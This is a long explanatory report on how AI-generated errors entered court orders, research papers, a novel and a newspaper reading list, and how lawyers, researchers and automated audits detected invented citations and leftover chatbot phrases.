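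The reference to *Cousins* most likely survived because the state's lawyers had not listed it in their motion. The motion, which Ropes & Gray quoted, set out four kinds of error: wrong parties, unsupported allegations, phrases that were not in the law, and the four missing declarations. When the court sent out its correction, it acknowledged errors about "improper parties and factual allegations". Wingate's staff seem to have worked through the state's complaints without checking the rest of the order, although nobody involved has confirmed this.

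The state's list also shaped Senator Charles Grassley's questions in October. He cited the Mississippi Today article in a footnote but asked Wingate to account only for the misstatements in the state's motion. Wingate's answer covered the same errors and did not mention *Cousins*. He said staff had posted an early draft that nobody had reviewed. That could account for the order of 20 July, but not for the corrected version, which his office issued when it already knew the first one was unreliable and could have found the problem with a single search for *Cousins*.

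Reporters can publish doubts about a citation, but they cannot make a judge respond. The parties probably also had little reason to revisit the restraining order, because Wingate replaced it in August 2025 with a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order that the state then appealed. According to Arrington, *Cousins* came up again when the appeals judges heard the case, 13 months after Vance and Bose had failed to find it.

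### The senator's letter and the judge's answer

Frohock had told Vance and Bose that lawyers cannot demand explanations from judges the way judges can from lawyers. She expected nobody to learn what had happened unless an appeals court insisted. Congress asked first, when Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote on 6 October to Wingate and to Judge Julien Neals, who had withdrawn an opinion in New Jersey.

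In a letter, Grassley (2025) asked Wingate nine questions, beginning with whether anyone in the judge's office had used generative AI. He also pointed to *Lewis v. Entergy Mississippi LLC*, another case assigned to Wingate in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi, in which a magistrate judge had just ordered a lawyer to explain under oath how nonexistent cases had got into a brief. In that order, the magistrate judge described looking up one citation and finding an unrelated appeal over student loan fraud. Grassley asked how the lawyer's errors differed from the ones Wingate had called clerical.

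Wingate (2025) replied on 21 October in a letter to the director of the federal courts' administrative office, who was to pass it on to Grassley. A law clerk, a junior lawyer who helps a judge with research and drafting, had used Perplexity, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up an answer. Wingate wrote that the clerk used it "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket, and entered nothing confidential. He said his office normally put every draft through several reviews, including a citation check, but this one had gone through none of them. By "clerical" he had meant that someone failed to confirm certain information, not that there was an error in the legal reasoning. He now required a second clerk to review every draft, and staff to print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it.

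Wingate's letter confirms that a member of his staff used AI on the order. It does not show which errors came from Perplexity, and he did not write it under oath. He explained what he had meant by "clerical" but did not otherwise answer Grassley's comparison with the lawyer in *Lewis*.

### The copy attached to a motion

Wingate said he hid the original order because a flawed draft would confuse people and litigants without lawyers might cite it. The clerk's office kept a copy under its record-retention rules, but the public could no longer open the order where it had first appeared.

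The state's lawyers had a copy, however, and attached it as an exhibit to their motion of 28 July. The appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Mississippi, later said it was "grateful" and "lucky" that they had. Appeals courts normally work from the documents filed in the court below, so without the exhibit the judges would have had only the corrected order, stamped 20 July, and the state's short description of what had been wrong with the first one. Corder's article in the Magnolia Tribune also linked to the original, but that link was not part of the case file.

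Wingate's staff noted on the docket that the July order had been replaced. But the corrected order did not mention the earlier version, as Grassley complained, so a reader who opened only the corrected order would not have known about it.

### The Fifth Circuit's ruling

On 21 August 2026 the appeals court's clerk told the lawyers to be ready to argue whether a different judge should take over the case. *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* (Vance and Bose, 2026) reported the hearing ten days later. Rob McDuff, the plaintiffs' lawyer, agreed that relying on incorrect AI material was serious, but said "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the order. The Star Herald's *State argues Fifth Circuit should remand Mississippi's anti-DEI law case* reported that he also argued Wingate had made his decision before anyone wrote the AI draft. The state's lawyer, Anthony Shults,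 objected most to Wingate calling the errors clerical and refusing to explain.

McDuff's point has some force, since a judge can reach a defensible result and sign a badly drafted explanation of it. But to grant a restraining order, a court must find that the plaintiffs would likely suffer irreparable harm without it. The invented claim that three institutions had already cancelled programs bears directly on that finding, and statements from four affected people might too. Such errors are hard to separate from the reasons for the order, even if Wingate would have granted it anyway.

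On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit vacated the preliminary injunction and sent the case to a different judge. Judge Jerry Smith called the district court proceedings "a botch job, to say the least" and wrote of "extraordinarily grave errors". The court imposed no sanction on Wingate and did not decide whether the Mississippi law is constitutional. One of the three judges, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which contains the orders.

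Law360's *'Grave Errors'* attributed the outcome to the judge's careless use of AI, but the ruling also rested on the appeals court's finding that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. The court was reviewing the August injunction, which came after the restraining order. It found that the parties, quotations and case were fabricated, but the evidence that AI was involved is Wingate's admission. Robinson notes that the court relied on Wingate's own account of how the errors arose.

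### Judge Neals's withdrawn opinion

On 30 June 2025, Judge Neals of the federal court in New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders who said the drug company CorMedix had lied about one of its products. On 22 July Andrew Lichtman, a partner at Willkie Farr & Gallagher who represented CorMedix, wrote to Neals to point out a series of errors in his opinion. Neals withdrew it the next day.

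In a letter excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion* (2025), Lichtman wrote that Neals had reported three decisions as denying motions to dismiss when the courts had granted them. Neals had also quoted passages that were not in the decisions he cited. He had attributed two more quotations to CorMedix or its chief executive, though the shareholders had never alleged that either had said them. One was that the company had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing".

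Such errors are harder to detect than *Cousins*. Boing Boing's *Smell of AI on judge's opinion with made-up citations* (2025) described them as citations of nonexistent sources, but the examples in ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* mostly involve real cases that Neals misdescribed. For one, he gave a court and year that did not match, and he may have meant a different decision with the same name. Checking that each case existed would have missed most of these errors, so somebody had to read the decisions to find them.

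Within about three weeks, plaintiffs' lawyers in another lawsuit against a drug company had cited Neals's flawed opinion as new authority in their favour. Lawyers at the firm Cooley read the opinion and objected earlier in July, before Lichtman did, and the plaintiffs' lawyers said they would withdraw the citation. Lichtman mentioned this dispute in his letter, though he did not ask Neals to reconsider the ruling itself.

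Bloomberg Law observed at the time that neither set of lawyers had mentioned AI in its complaint. Reuters soon quoted an unnamed person familiar with the matter, who said that a temporary assistant had used an AI platform. Neals confirmed that AI had been used only after Grassley wrote to him. On 20 October, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. His office had already banned generative AI for research and drafting, but he had told staff about the ban only orally. He has since put it in writing.

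The intern had used ChatGPT for the opinion in violation of both the judge's policy and the law school's. A review of the draft might have caught the errors, but, as in Mississippi, staff had posted an early version without one. Neals and Wingate wrote to the same official a day apart, and some sentences in their letters are nearly identical, including one saying that the draft "should have never been docketed". They may have worked from a shared template, so the letters are less useful as independent accounts of what went wrong.

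Neals issued a new opinion on 19 August and again refused to dismiss the case. In the letter to Neals, Grassley (2025) complained that this opinion did not mention the withdrawn one. Neals answered by quoting a footnote in the new opinion, which says that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" and then withdrawn it. The footnote does not explain what was wrong with the draft or mention that an intern had used ChatGPT.

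### Orders that a party's lawyer drafted

In many American courts, the winning side's lawyer writes a proposed order for the judge to sign. Invented citations in the lawyer's draft can therefore end up in the court's order even if no one in the judge's office used an AI tool.

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, decided on 30 June 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals reviewed a trial judge's order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The order refused a wife's request to reopen her divorce, which she had made on the grounds that her husband had not properly notified her of the case. The husband's lawyer had apparently written the order. When the wife pointed out the nonexistent cases on appeal, he responded with a brief containing eleven more citations that were either invented or irrelevant, including one in support of a request that the wife pay his legal fees.

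The losing party noticed the fake cases only after the trial judge had signed the order, so for a time they were part of a binding decision about her divorce. The Court of Appeals vacated the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500. It thought the irregularities suggested generative AI, an inference based on the errors rather than an admission.

In May 2026 Georgia's highest court ruled in *Payne v. State*, a criminal appeal in which a trial judge had likewise adopted a party's invented citations. Two Georgia appeal courts had now dealt with the problem within a year. Both cases were appealed, but a party who cannot afford an appeal, or does not think to check the citations, may be left with such an order.

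### Quick to notice, slow to explain

The errors in the two federal orders became known much sooner than their cause.

| | Wingate, Mississippi | Neals, New Jersey |
|---|---|---|
| Judge issues the order | 20 July 2025 | 30 June 2025 |
| Lawyers in the case report errors to the judge | 22 July (day 2) | 22 July (day 22) |
| Judge replaces or withdraws it | 23 July (day 3) | 23 July (day 23) |
| Press raises AI | 28 July (day 8) | by 25 July (day 25) |
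| Judge admits that staff used AI | 21 October (day 93) | 20 October (day 112) |

Lawyers are much less likely to skim an order than an opponent's brief, because an order decides what their clients can do next. Wingate's order in Mississippi also contained errors about the parties themselves, which is why it drew a complaint within two days, while Neals's misdescribed cases drew one after about three weeks.

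The admissions took about as long as the one in *Mata*, but the judge in that case could demand answers. The lawyers in Mississippi could only ask Wingate to explain himself, and he refused. They also had to keep appearing before him, which may be one reason their first motion politely asked for clarification and did not mention AI. Grassley had no power over the case either, but he chaired the committee that oversees the federal courts, and Wingate answered him within about two weeks.

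## Chatbot phrases left in research papers and novels

Research papers have no equivalent of the opposing side in a court case, which has a reason to check what is filed. By the time a paper is published, its co-authors, reviewers and editors have all approved it, and only readers are left to find whatever they missed. That has included text that a chatbot had plainly produced.

### A button label in Physica Scripta

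On 9 August 2023 the journal *Physica Scripta* published a paper on new solutions to an equation in mathematical physics. Its third page contained the stray words "Regenerate response". In early releases of ChatGPT, this was the label on a button that made the chatbot try again, and someone had copied it along with the answer.

Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse who looks for flawed papers, noticed the phrase and posted a screenshot on PubPeer, a website where researchers comment on published work. The authors admitted to the journal that they had used ChatGPT to help draft the manuscript. The publisher decided to retract the paper because they had not declared this when they submitted it, according to UNIRIS, an information service of the University of Lausanne. Kim Eggleton, who is responsible for peer review and research integrity at IOP Publishing, called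 the omission a breach of the company's ethics policies.

The authors had submitted the paper in May and revised it in July, so the phrase stayed in the paper through about two months of review and then typesetting. After publication, the allegation, the admission and the decision to retract took about a month in all, whereas in *Mata* the admission alone took 85 days. The retraction notice appeared in the next issue. The *Physica Scripta* authors could less easily deny anything, since a button label has no innocent reason to be in a physics paper. Nobody had to show that the mathematics was wrong, and the retraction does not mean that it was.

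By October 2023, Cabanac had used PubPeer to report more than 30 papers containing "Regenerate response" and had found nine containing "As an AI language model, I ...", according to Retraction Watch, a news site that covers retractions. The count excluded predatory journals, which charge authors and check little. One of the papers, in *Environmental Science and Pollution Research*, was about using renewable energy to clean up contaminated soil. Cabanac asked how the phrase had survived "proofreading by the coauthors, editors, referees, copy editors, and typesetters". He also raised the possibility that the named authors had bought the paper from a paper mill, a business that produces papers and sells places on the author list.

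Springer Nature, which publishes that journal, retracted the paper in 2024. It cited "nonstandard phrases" in the notice and did not mention AI. Two publishers had retracted papers over the same two words, but a search of retraction notices for "ChatGPT" or "AI" would find only one of the two.

Cabanac, who is not a native English speaker, uses the translation program DeepL himself, but he reads the result and corrects it. He objects to text that goes beyond what the researchers had in mind, such as made-up data or references to works they never read.

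### Searching for fixed phrases

Cabanac already had a tool for finding such papers. His Problematic Paper Screener, which predates ChatGPT, searches the scientific literature for wording typical of fabricated papers. In *Decontamination of the scientific literature*, Cabanac (2022) set out the larger aim of finding and removing paper-mill products before they mislead researchers or software reviewing the literature.

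The tool's best-known targets are "tortured phrases", odd substitutes for standard terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". They arise when someone runs text through paraphrasing software to hide plagiarism, and the software replaces technical terms word by word. Once a person has recognised such a phrase, the tool can search for it in millions of papers. A person then reads each flagged passage, decides whether the phrase has a proper reason to be there, and reports it on PubPeer if not. The same procedure works for "Regenerate response".

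Someone has to read each search result, because a paper about chatbots may quote the phrases that chatbots produce. An article on ChatGPT's interface can name its buttons, and a study of how chatbots refuse requests will repeat "As an AI language model" many times. After the lithium battery paper that opened with "Certainly, here is a possible introduction" became notorious in March 2024, many people searched for such phrases and posted alarming totals. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The latest crisis* (2024) advised looking more closely at those results before concluding that the problem was widespread.

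A publisher can also blame the wrong software for a phrase. Sage retracted a 2022 paper containing tortured phrases and attributed them to a large language model. Cabanac objected on PubPeer that the paper had come out months before ChatGPT, and that he could reproduce its phrases with Spinbot, a paraphrasing program, but not with LLMs. In January 2026 Sage corrected its notice, conceding that it had "incorrectly cited the origin", as Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer* (2026) reported. The phrases were still good evidence against the paper, but not evidence of LLM use.

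Fixed phrases also go out of date. "Regenerate response" comes from early releases of ChatGPT, so searching for it mostly turns up papers from 2023 and shortly after. Authors who know about a phrase can delete it in seconds.

### The first 768 examples in Academ-AI

Alex Glynn has assembled the largest of these collections, Academ-AI, and analysed its first 768 examples in a paper last updated in November 2025. They come from journals, conference proceedings and textbooks, including some from highly respected publishers. Glynn recognised nearly all of them by leftover chatbot phrases.

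An earlier version of the analysis covered the first 500 examples. In 69 of them, the text addressed the reader as "you", as a chatbot does. One paper on vehicle networks invited readers to supply more details "so that I can offer more specific insights". Another 58 examples, some of which may also be among the 69, contained the phrase "Regenerate response". In 43, the text described its author as a language model, and in a partly overlapping group of 43, it warned that it had no access to some kind of data.

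Glynn thinks editors and reviewers may have missed some of these phrases because they did not know how chatbots write. A stray "I" in a paper with several authors looks like a slip. Unfamiliarity with chatbots is a weaker explanation for missing a phrase like "as of my last knowledge update", which makes no sense in a research paper whoever wrote it. Glynn worries that people who overlooked such a phrase probably overlooked other things too.

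In March 2024, the chatbot button label "Regenerate response" appeared in the reference list of a *PLOS ONE* paper on blended learning. The editors checked the whole list and found that 18 of the 76 references did not seem to exist, which might have gone unnoticed without the stray label. They retracted the paper the next month. The retraction notice lists only Grammarly, a writing assistant, as the AI tool used.

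The journal that retracted the lithium battery paper cited duplicated text and images as well as undisclosed AI use, according to Times Higher Education's *We must set the rules for AI use in scientific writing*. A report on an operation on a four-month-old girl included a chatbot's apology that it had no access to "patient-specific data". The publisher removed the report, noting that the AI use broke its policy but was not the reason for the removal. Cases like these are poor evidence of how seriously journals take undisclosed AI use on its own, because the chatbot phrase often only prompted someone to check the paper for problems.

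About one in five of the 500 examples came from a major publisher with an explicit policy against undeclared AI use. Glynn also found that the journals in the collection charged authors higher fees on average, and had higher citation scores, than others in two large indexes. Glynn concludes that the journals with the most money to spend on checking were the ones that failed to check. The pattern may be partly due to how such papers are found. People read and search well-known journals more, so the same phrase is more likely to be noticed there.

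Journals corrected or retracted only 15 of the 500 papers after publication. They retracted six, formally corrected five and changed five without notice; one paper had both a formal correction and an unannounced change. For the 11 papers with a formal notice, the median time from publication to notice was 104 days. The median was 50 days for retractions and 120 for corrections, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance.

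Corrections often left the article in breach of the rule that prompted them. Researchers who had published a paper in the journal *Toxins* explained that they had used ChatGPT to edit the English of a late addition and, in their haste, had forgotten to delete "regenerate response". The publisher, MDPI, deleted the phrase but added no declaration of AI use. Sage announced that the acknowledgements of a paper in the *European Journal of Mass Spectrometry* now disclosed the use of ChatGPT, but Glynn found neither the disclosure nor any change to the AI-generated passage. Only one of the five formally corrected papers ended up complying with its publisher's policy.

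### Silent corrections

Five journals in the collection simply took the phrase out. Researchers in the field call such silent corrections "stealth corrections".

In 2023, the *Journal of Engineering Researcher and Lecturer* published a study of how students respond to e-learning, with "Regenerate response" in the text. Cabanac reported it on PubPeer in May of that year, and the journal later removed the phrase without a notice. By 27 September 2024 the article had a new sentence, in which the authors said they had used AI only for proofreading and that the ideas and content were their own. By 20 November that sentence had been removed too. Only Cabanac's comment and Glynn's notes now show that the phrase and the sentence were in the article.

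In two of the other cases, in *Toxicology* and *Information Fusion*, each paper's first author confirmed on PubPeer that the phrase came from an AI tool. *Information Fusion* eventually published a formal note and an acknowledgement, but *Toxicology* had added no declaration when Glynn last checked. In the fifth case, *African Security Review* said it had republished an editorial with "minor changes" but did not say what they were, so Glynn counts it as closer to a silent correction than a formal one.

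Silent corrections were a problem before chatbots. René Aquarius, a neurosurgery researcher in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, drew attention to them while working on something else. In March 2024 he used PubPeer to question a figure in a 2016 paper on the blood-brain barrier. An author replied that the team was checking the original data. A month later the figure had changed, but the journal had published no notice of the change. It published one in July, after Aquarius complained again.

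Aquarius, Cabanac, Glynn and two others then searched PubPeer for comments with words such as "no erratum" and "stealth", and asked other volunteers for examples. *The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2024) listed 131 articles from 2005 to 2024 that journals had changed without notice. Retraction Watch's *'Stealth corrections'* (2024) reported that 76 were in one cancer journal. In 92 of the 131, the journal had changed the content itself, such as figures, data or text, according to Physics World's *Seen a paper changed without notification?*. The team added 32 more in February 2026, bringing the total to 163.

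Most of these silent corrections have nothing to do with AI. More than half of the 32 new cases came from MDPI, and in 16 of those the publisher had moved articles out of special issues edited by one of the articles' authors. The total doesn't show how common silent corrections are, because proving one requires someone to have kept the earlier version or described it in public before it changed. Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues write in *Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity* (2026) that they must have found only a small minority.

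Publishers disagree about which changes to published articles need a notice. Elsevier told Retraction Watch that it does not correct articles without one. Yet *Toxicology* and *Information Fusion* are Elsevier journals, and in the 2026 update Aquarius and colleagues describe further Elsevier papers with silently replaced images. MDPI broadly agreed with the criticism and introduced a "minor correction" label for changes that do not affect the science. It still said that moving an article out of a special issue needs no notice. Julia Rohrer, a psychologist at Leipzig University, sees no harm in quietly fixing trivial mistakes, and once had a missing middle initial restored that way. Rohrer was much more concerned about journals that remove figures, authors' names or signs of ChatGPT use.

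The leftover button label "Regenerate response" may be the only reason a reader has to check the rest of a paper. If the editors of *PLOS ONE* had just deleted it, the 18 doubtful references would have stayed in the article with nothing to draw attention to them.

After the team publicised its first 131 cases of silent correction, 11 articles were retracted, nine received an expression of concern, five received a correction notice and 17 reverted to the original version. At most 42 of the 131, or about a third, had any of these outcomes.

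### Commentaries in Neurosurgical Review

A journal can also discover undisclosed AI use through a surge in submissions, even when they contain no leftover chatbot phrases. In late 2024 *Neurosurgical Review*, a Springer Nature journal, stopped accepting letters and commentaries because it had received so many that looked machine-written. By about the second week of February 2025, it had retracted 129 papers since the start of the year, Retraction Watch reported in *As Springer Nature journal clears AI papers, one university’s retractions rise drastically*.

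The editor gave the same two reasons in each of the new notices: the authors had submitted a number of comments on the journal's articles within a short time, and the texts showed "strong indications" that an LLM had generated them without proper disclosure. Commentaries are easy to produce this way because they need no new data and a chatbot can write one from the article it comments on. Researchers at Saveetha University in Chennai had written 87 of the retracted pieces, including 35 by two people at its dental college.

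The publisher did not say what the indications in the texts were and declined to give Retraction Watch more detail. The number and timing of submissions are good evidence that something was wrong with the group as a whole, but weaker evidence about any single commentary. These are the publisher's findings, and the notices do not mention any admission.

One of the two dental college researchers, Sivakamavalli Jeyachandran, disagreed with the retractions. He told Retraction Watch that retraction is meant for serious misconduct, such as fabricated data, plagiarism or harmful misinformation, and "not procedural oversights". He said his articles were commentaries that contained no invented data and did not breach the journal's policy. He also warned that retracting papers merely for undisclosed AI assistance makes the line between acceptable and unacceptable practice less clear.

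The journal's policy required authors to document any use of an LLM beyond copy editing, and the final text had to reflect their own original work. Whether Jeyachandran broke the policy therefore depends on how much of the writing the LLM did, which the published notices do not establish.

His broader objection is stronger for a paper like the one in *Physica Scripta* than for a commentary. The paper's solutions to an equation are right or wrong whoever drafted the prose, and a correction declaring the use of ChatGPT would have told readers what they needed to know. A commentary is mostly its author's judgement of someone else's research, so if an LLM supplied that judgement, little of the commentary would be worth keeping even with a declaration.

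Glynn defends strict enforcement for a different reason. If journals let even obvious undeclared AI use pass, authors learn that they can safely ignore the rule. Researchers now routinely declare financial conflicts of interest, partly because concealing one can have serious consequences. But enforcement mainly penalizes careless authors, since someone who deletes the telltale phrases and declares nothing is unlikely to be punished. Glynn still expects it to encourage even some unscrupulous authors to declare, in case their AI use can be detected, but warns that once chatbots' typical phrases are widely known, or detectors become more reliable, such authors may disguise AI text instead of checking it thoroughly.

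### An editing note in a romance novel

Readers have also found leftover chatbot phrases in fiction. In May 2025, readers of *Darkhollow Academy: Year 2*, a self-published fantasy romance by Lena McDonald, found a sentence in the third chapter beginning "I've rewritten the passage to align more with J. Bree's style". J. Bree is another writer in the genre. The sentence reads like a chatbot's reply to a prompt, though news reports called it the prompt itself.

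Readers shared screenshots of the sentence in online reviews, but it was gone when 404 Media bought a copy. A self-published author can upload a new file to Amazon at any time without the store having to tell readers what changed, so the screenshots preserved the evidence, as PubPeer comments do for journal articles. The 404 Media article also described two other romance novels that contained similar text.

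McDonald admitted in a statement on Amazon that AI had helped her edit and shape parts of the book. She said that she was a full-time teacher and a mother who could not afford a professional editor, and that leaving the sentence in was a mistake. She apologised to readers and other writers. Her statement does not specify how much of the prose AI produced. The leftover sentence suggests that AI did more than copy editing, since a chatbot had apparently rewritten a passage to resemble another author's work.

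Amazon requires self-publishing authors to tell it about AI-generated text, but not about text they wrote themselves and then improved with AI, and it does not pass this information on to readers. Buyers of the book therefore had no way to know about the AI use before the third chapter.

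## References and books that do not exist

An invented book or research paper is harder to spot than a leftover chatbot phrase, which an attentive reader can notice without looking anything up. The invented work usually has a plausible title and often a real author's name, so someone has to search for it to learn that it does not exist. Newspaper readers did so within days in May 2025, but readers of research papers seldom do.

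### The summer reading list

On Sunday 18 May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times carried "Heat Index", a 64-page supplement that recommended 15 books for the summer. The Philadelphia Inquirer had run it the previous Thursday, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Major newspapers ran summer reading list with book titles made up*. The writers' organisation PEN America reported that ten of the books did not exist, although the novelists named as their authors did. The invented books included *Tidewater*, attributed to Isabel Allende, about a family facing rising seas, and *The Last Algorithm*, attributed to Andy Weir, about an AI system that secretly influences world events. Axios' *Chicago paper's "reading list" full of fake, likely AI-generated titles* (2025) reports that the first real book, Françoise Sagan's *Bonjour Tristesse*, was eleventh on the list.

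A book podcaster known as Tina Books shared a picture of the page on Instagram, and the novelist Rachael King circulated it on Bluesky, according to Futurism. By the morning of Tuesday 20 May it had gone viral there. Kelly Jensen, an editor at the website Book Riot, looked the page up in a library's newspaper database to check that the picture was real. In a post quoted by TribLive, she assumed that ChatGPT had made up the titles. Some of the novelists also responded, including Min Jin Lee, who wrote that she had not written, and would not be writing, a novel called *Nightshade Market*.

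The same day, Marco Buscaglia, the freelance writer who produced the list, admitted in 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* that he had used AI and had not checked the result. The fake books were discovered about two days after the list ran in Chicago and five days after it ran in Philadelphia, and his admission followed within hours. Buscaglia had no client or court case to protect, and anyone with a library catalogue could have contradicted a denial.

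King Features, the Hearst company that had sold the supplement to both newspapers, ended its work with Buscaglia. It said he had broken its policy by not disclosing his use of AI, eWeek reported. He had also used AI for other stories in the supplement, and journalists at The Atlantic then found invented quotations and experts in it. One story quoted a Cornell "food anthropologist" on summer food trends, but The Guardian could not find this person in the university's staff directory. The book list had prompted people to check these other stories, which were published at the same time.

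No editor at the Sun-Times had read the supplement. In 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, Victor Lim of Chicago Public Media, which owns the newspaper, said the newspaper had never reviewed inserts from King Features. Staff assumed that King Features' editors had already checked the content because the company belonged to a newspaper publisher. The Sun-Times had lost a fifth of its staff to a buyout two months earlier, but by Lim's account no one there would have read the supplement anyway. He said the company would now require its own editors to review such material.

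The fake books on the list were easier to spot than fake references in a research paper. People look up recommended books because they want to buy or borrow them. Most of the novelists were famous enough for their fans to know what they had written. Two thirds of the listed books did not exist, so a reader who looked up just one would probably find a fake.

### References that name real people

Guillaume Cabanac, who had reported leftover chatbot phrases on PubPeer, found an invented reference that listed him as an author. Early in 2026, Google Scholar, a search engine for research, notified him that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him, but he did not recognise the work. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in *Nature*, reports that the cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published.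 But the reference gave the journal as *Nature*, and its DOI, the code that should lead to the cited work, did not lead to his preprint.

Cabanac reported the reference on PubPeer in January, and the journal corrected it in March. The paper was about using ChatGPT to estimate the carbon emissions of dental practices. Brett Duane, one of its authors, said the team had used ChatGPT to help find references and had verified them. Duane described this one as "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM suggestion" that had slipped in during drafting, and said the citation did not affect the paper's conclusions.

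Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, also found himself credited with a paper that does not exist, according to the site's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). But nobody gets a notice when the LLM has invented the authors as well. Zhao and colleagues found that people named in invented references were 22.2 percent less likely to match a real researcher's profile than people named in ordinary references.

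### How an automated reference check works

The alternative is to look up every reference by machine. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) did this for all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences and their workshops, which cover the computer processing of language.

The researchers used one program to extract the reference lists from the PDF files and another to split each entry into title, authors and other fields, which produced 741,656 references. They kept only those that mentioned arXiv, the preprint archive, or one of the field's conferences, because good catalogues of both exist. They then searched for each title in those catalogues and in two broader databases.

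They allowed for small slips by scoring how similar two titles were. The score is 1 − d/L, where d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other and L is the length of the longer one. They accepted scores of 0.9 or higher, so a 60-character title with three wrong letters passes, at 1 − 3/60 = 0.95. But the real paper "A systematic evaluation of large language models for natural language generation tasks" is listed in the database Semantic Scholar without its last three words. The full title has 86 characters and the short one 60, so the score is 1 − 26/86, or about 0.70, and an author who copied the short title would seem to have cited a paper that does not exist.

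This left 4,104 suspect references in 2,950 papers, which the researchers checked by hand. They followed any link, identifier or page number in the reference, and otherwise searched the web for the title. They counted a reference as invented if they found no such work, or only a similar one that differed in at least two important details, such as the title and the authors. Once they had confirmed one invented reference in a paper, they moved on to the next.

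They confirmed inventions in 295 papers, so nine out of ten papers that the software had picked out were false alarms. The hit rate depended heavily on how many references in a paper looked suspect:

| Suspect references in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed invention | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 76 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 37 | 41% |
| 4 or more | 77 | 59 | 77% |

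A conference that investigated only papers with four or more suspect references would waste little time but miss four fifths of the affected papers.

### Real references that fail to match

Many real sources are missing from scholarly databases, usually books, websites, government reports and articles in regional journals. Older works often have no DOI to search by. Nature's journalists manually checked the 100 most suspicious of some 4,000 publications from 2025. They confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65 and found that the references in 22 were genuine. They could not settle the other 13, some of which cited non-English articles in regional journals.

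Zhao and colleagues measured how much of the mismatch comes from causes like these. Their first search of two databases failed to match 4.9 percent of references. They then had an LLM set aside entries that were unlikely to be academic works, which cut the figure to 2.33 percent, and a second attempt at reading the titles cut it to 1.54 percent. These two steps removed more than two thirds of the apparently invented references before the team searched Google Scholar.

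Reference extraction can also fail without anyone noticing. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) rechecked an automated audit of 50 survey papers on AI and found 13 invented references in four of the papers. The audit had extracted no references from three of those four, so it could not have found the nine invented references they contained.

Ready-made checkers have the same trouble. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five on 104 references, 71 of which they had confirmed as sound and 33 as invented or otherwise faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 faulty references but also flagged 36 sound ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 sound ones but missed 15 faulty ones. As with the legal citation checkers, a person still has to look at each flag.

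### The audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers

The largest search for individual invented references is *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It used PubMed Central's collection of freely available papers published between 1 January 2023 and 18 February 2026, which contained 125.6 million references. To avoid false alarms from books and websites, it checked only the 97.1 million references (77 percent) with a PubMed identifier, a number that the main index of medical research assigns to each entry.

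For each of these, the researchers retrieved the record behind the number and compared it with the reference in the citing paper. Software removed errors caused by faulty extraction, and an LLM filtered out informal titles. For example, "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID" was probably a careless reference to a real article with a much longer title about people with intellectual disabilities. The researchers then searched four databases for the remaining references. They recorded an ordinary error if they found the work under another number, and a fabrication if they found it nowhere.

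The audit flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and put the precision at 91 percent, so about 360 of the 4,046 may not be fabrications. The sample did not measure how many fabrications the audit missed. It probably missed many, because it could only catch those that carried a PubMed number. A paper that does not exist has no number of its own, so the number usually belonged to another paper.

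The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose steeply in both audits, and the smaller Nature check gives a third figure for 2025:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues, biomedical papers | 0.04% | – | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Sakai and colleagues, language-processing papers | – | 0.28% | 2.59% | – |
| Naddaf and Quill, papers and books from five publishers | – | – | at least 1.6% | – |

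In the biomedical audit, these rates correspond to one paper in 2,828, one in 458 and one in 277. News reports usually gave a twelvefold rise, from about 4 per 10,000 papers to 51.3 at the end of 2025. Those figures seem to be counts of fabricated references rather than affected papers, since one paper in 277 is only 36 per 10,000.

Language-processing researchers were early and heavy users of LLMs, which may explain much of their higher rate. The choice of method matters at least as much. Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025, about twice as many as Topaz and colleagues identified there over more than three years. Zhao and colleagues included references without a PubMed number, but they assumed that ordinary mismatches would have stayed at their pre-LLM level. Topaz and colleagues did not need that assumption, and their count is best read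 as a minimum.

### From an invented reference to AI use

People miscited papers long before LLMs, so it matters whether the rate rose after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Most of the audits start too late to show this, but Zhao and colleagues' data begin in 2020. The share of unmatched references was steady in the years before ChatGPT. By August 2025 it had risen above that level by 0.39 percentage points on arXiv, 0.27 in PubMed Central, 0.21 on the biology archive bioRxiv and 1.91 on SSRN, an archive used mostly in the social sciences and law. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a much smaller study of research on teaching computing, also found an increase. It confirmed 30 invented references by hand, all in the most recent part of the dataset, and the number at one conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

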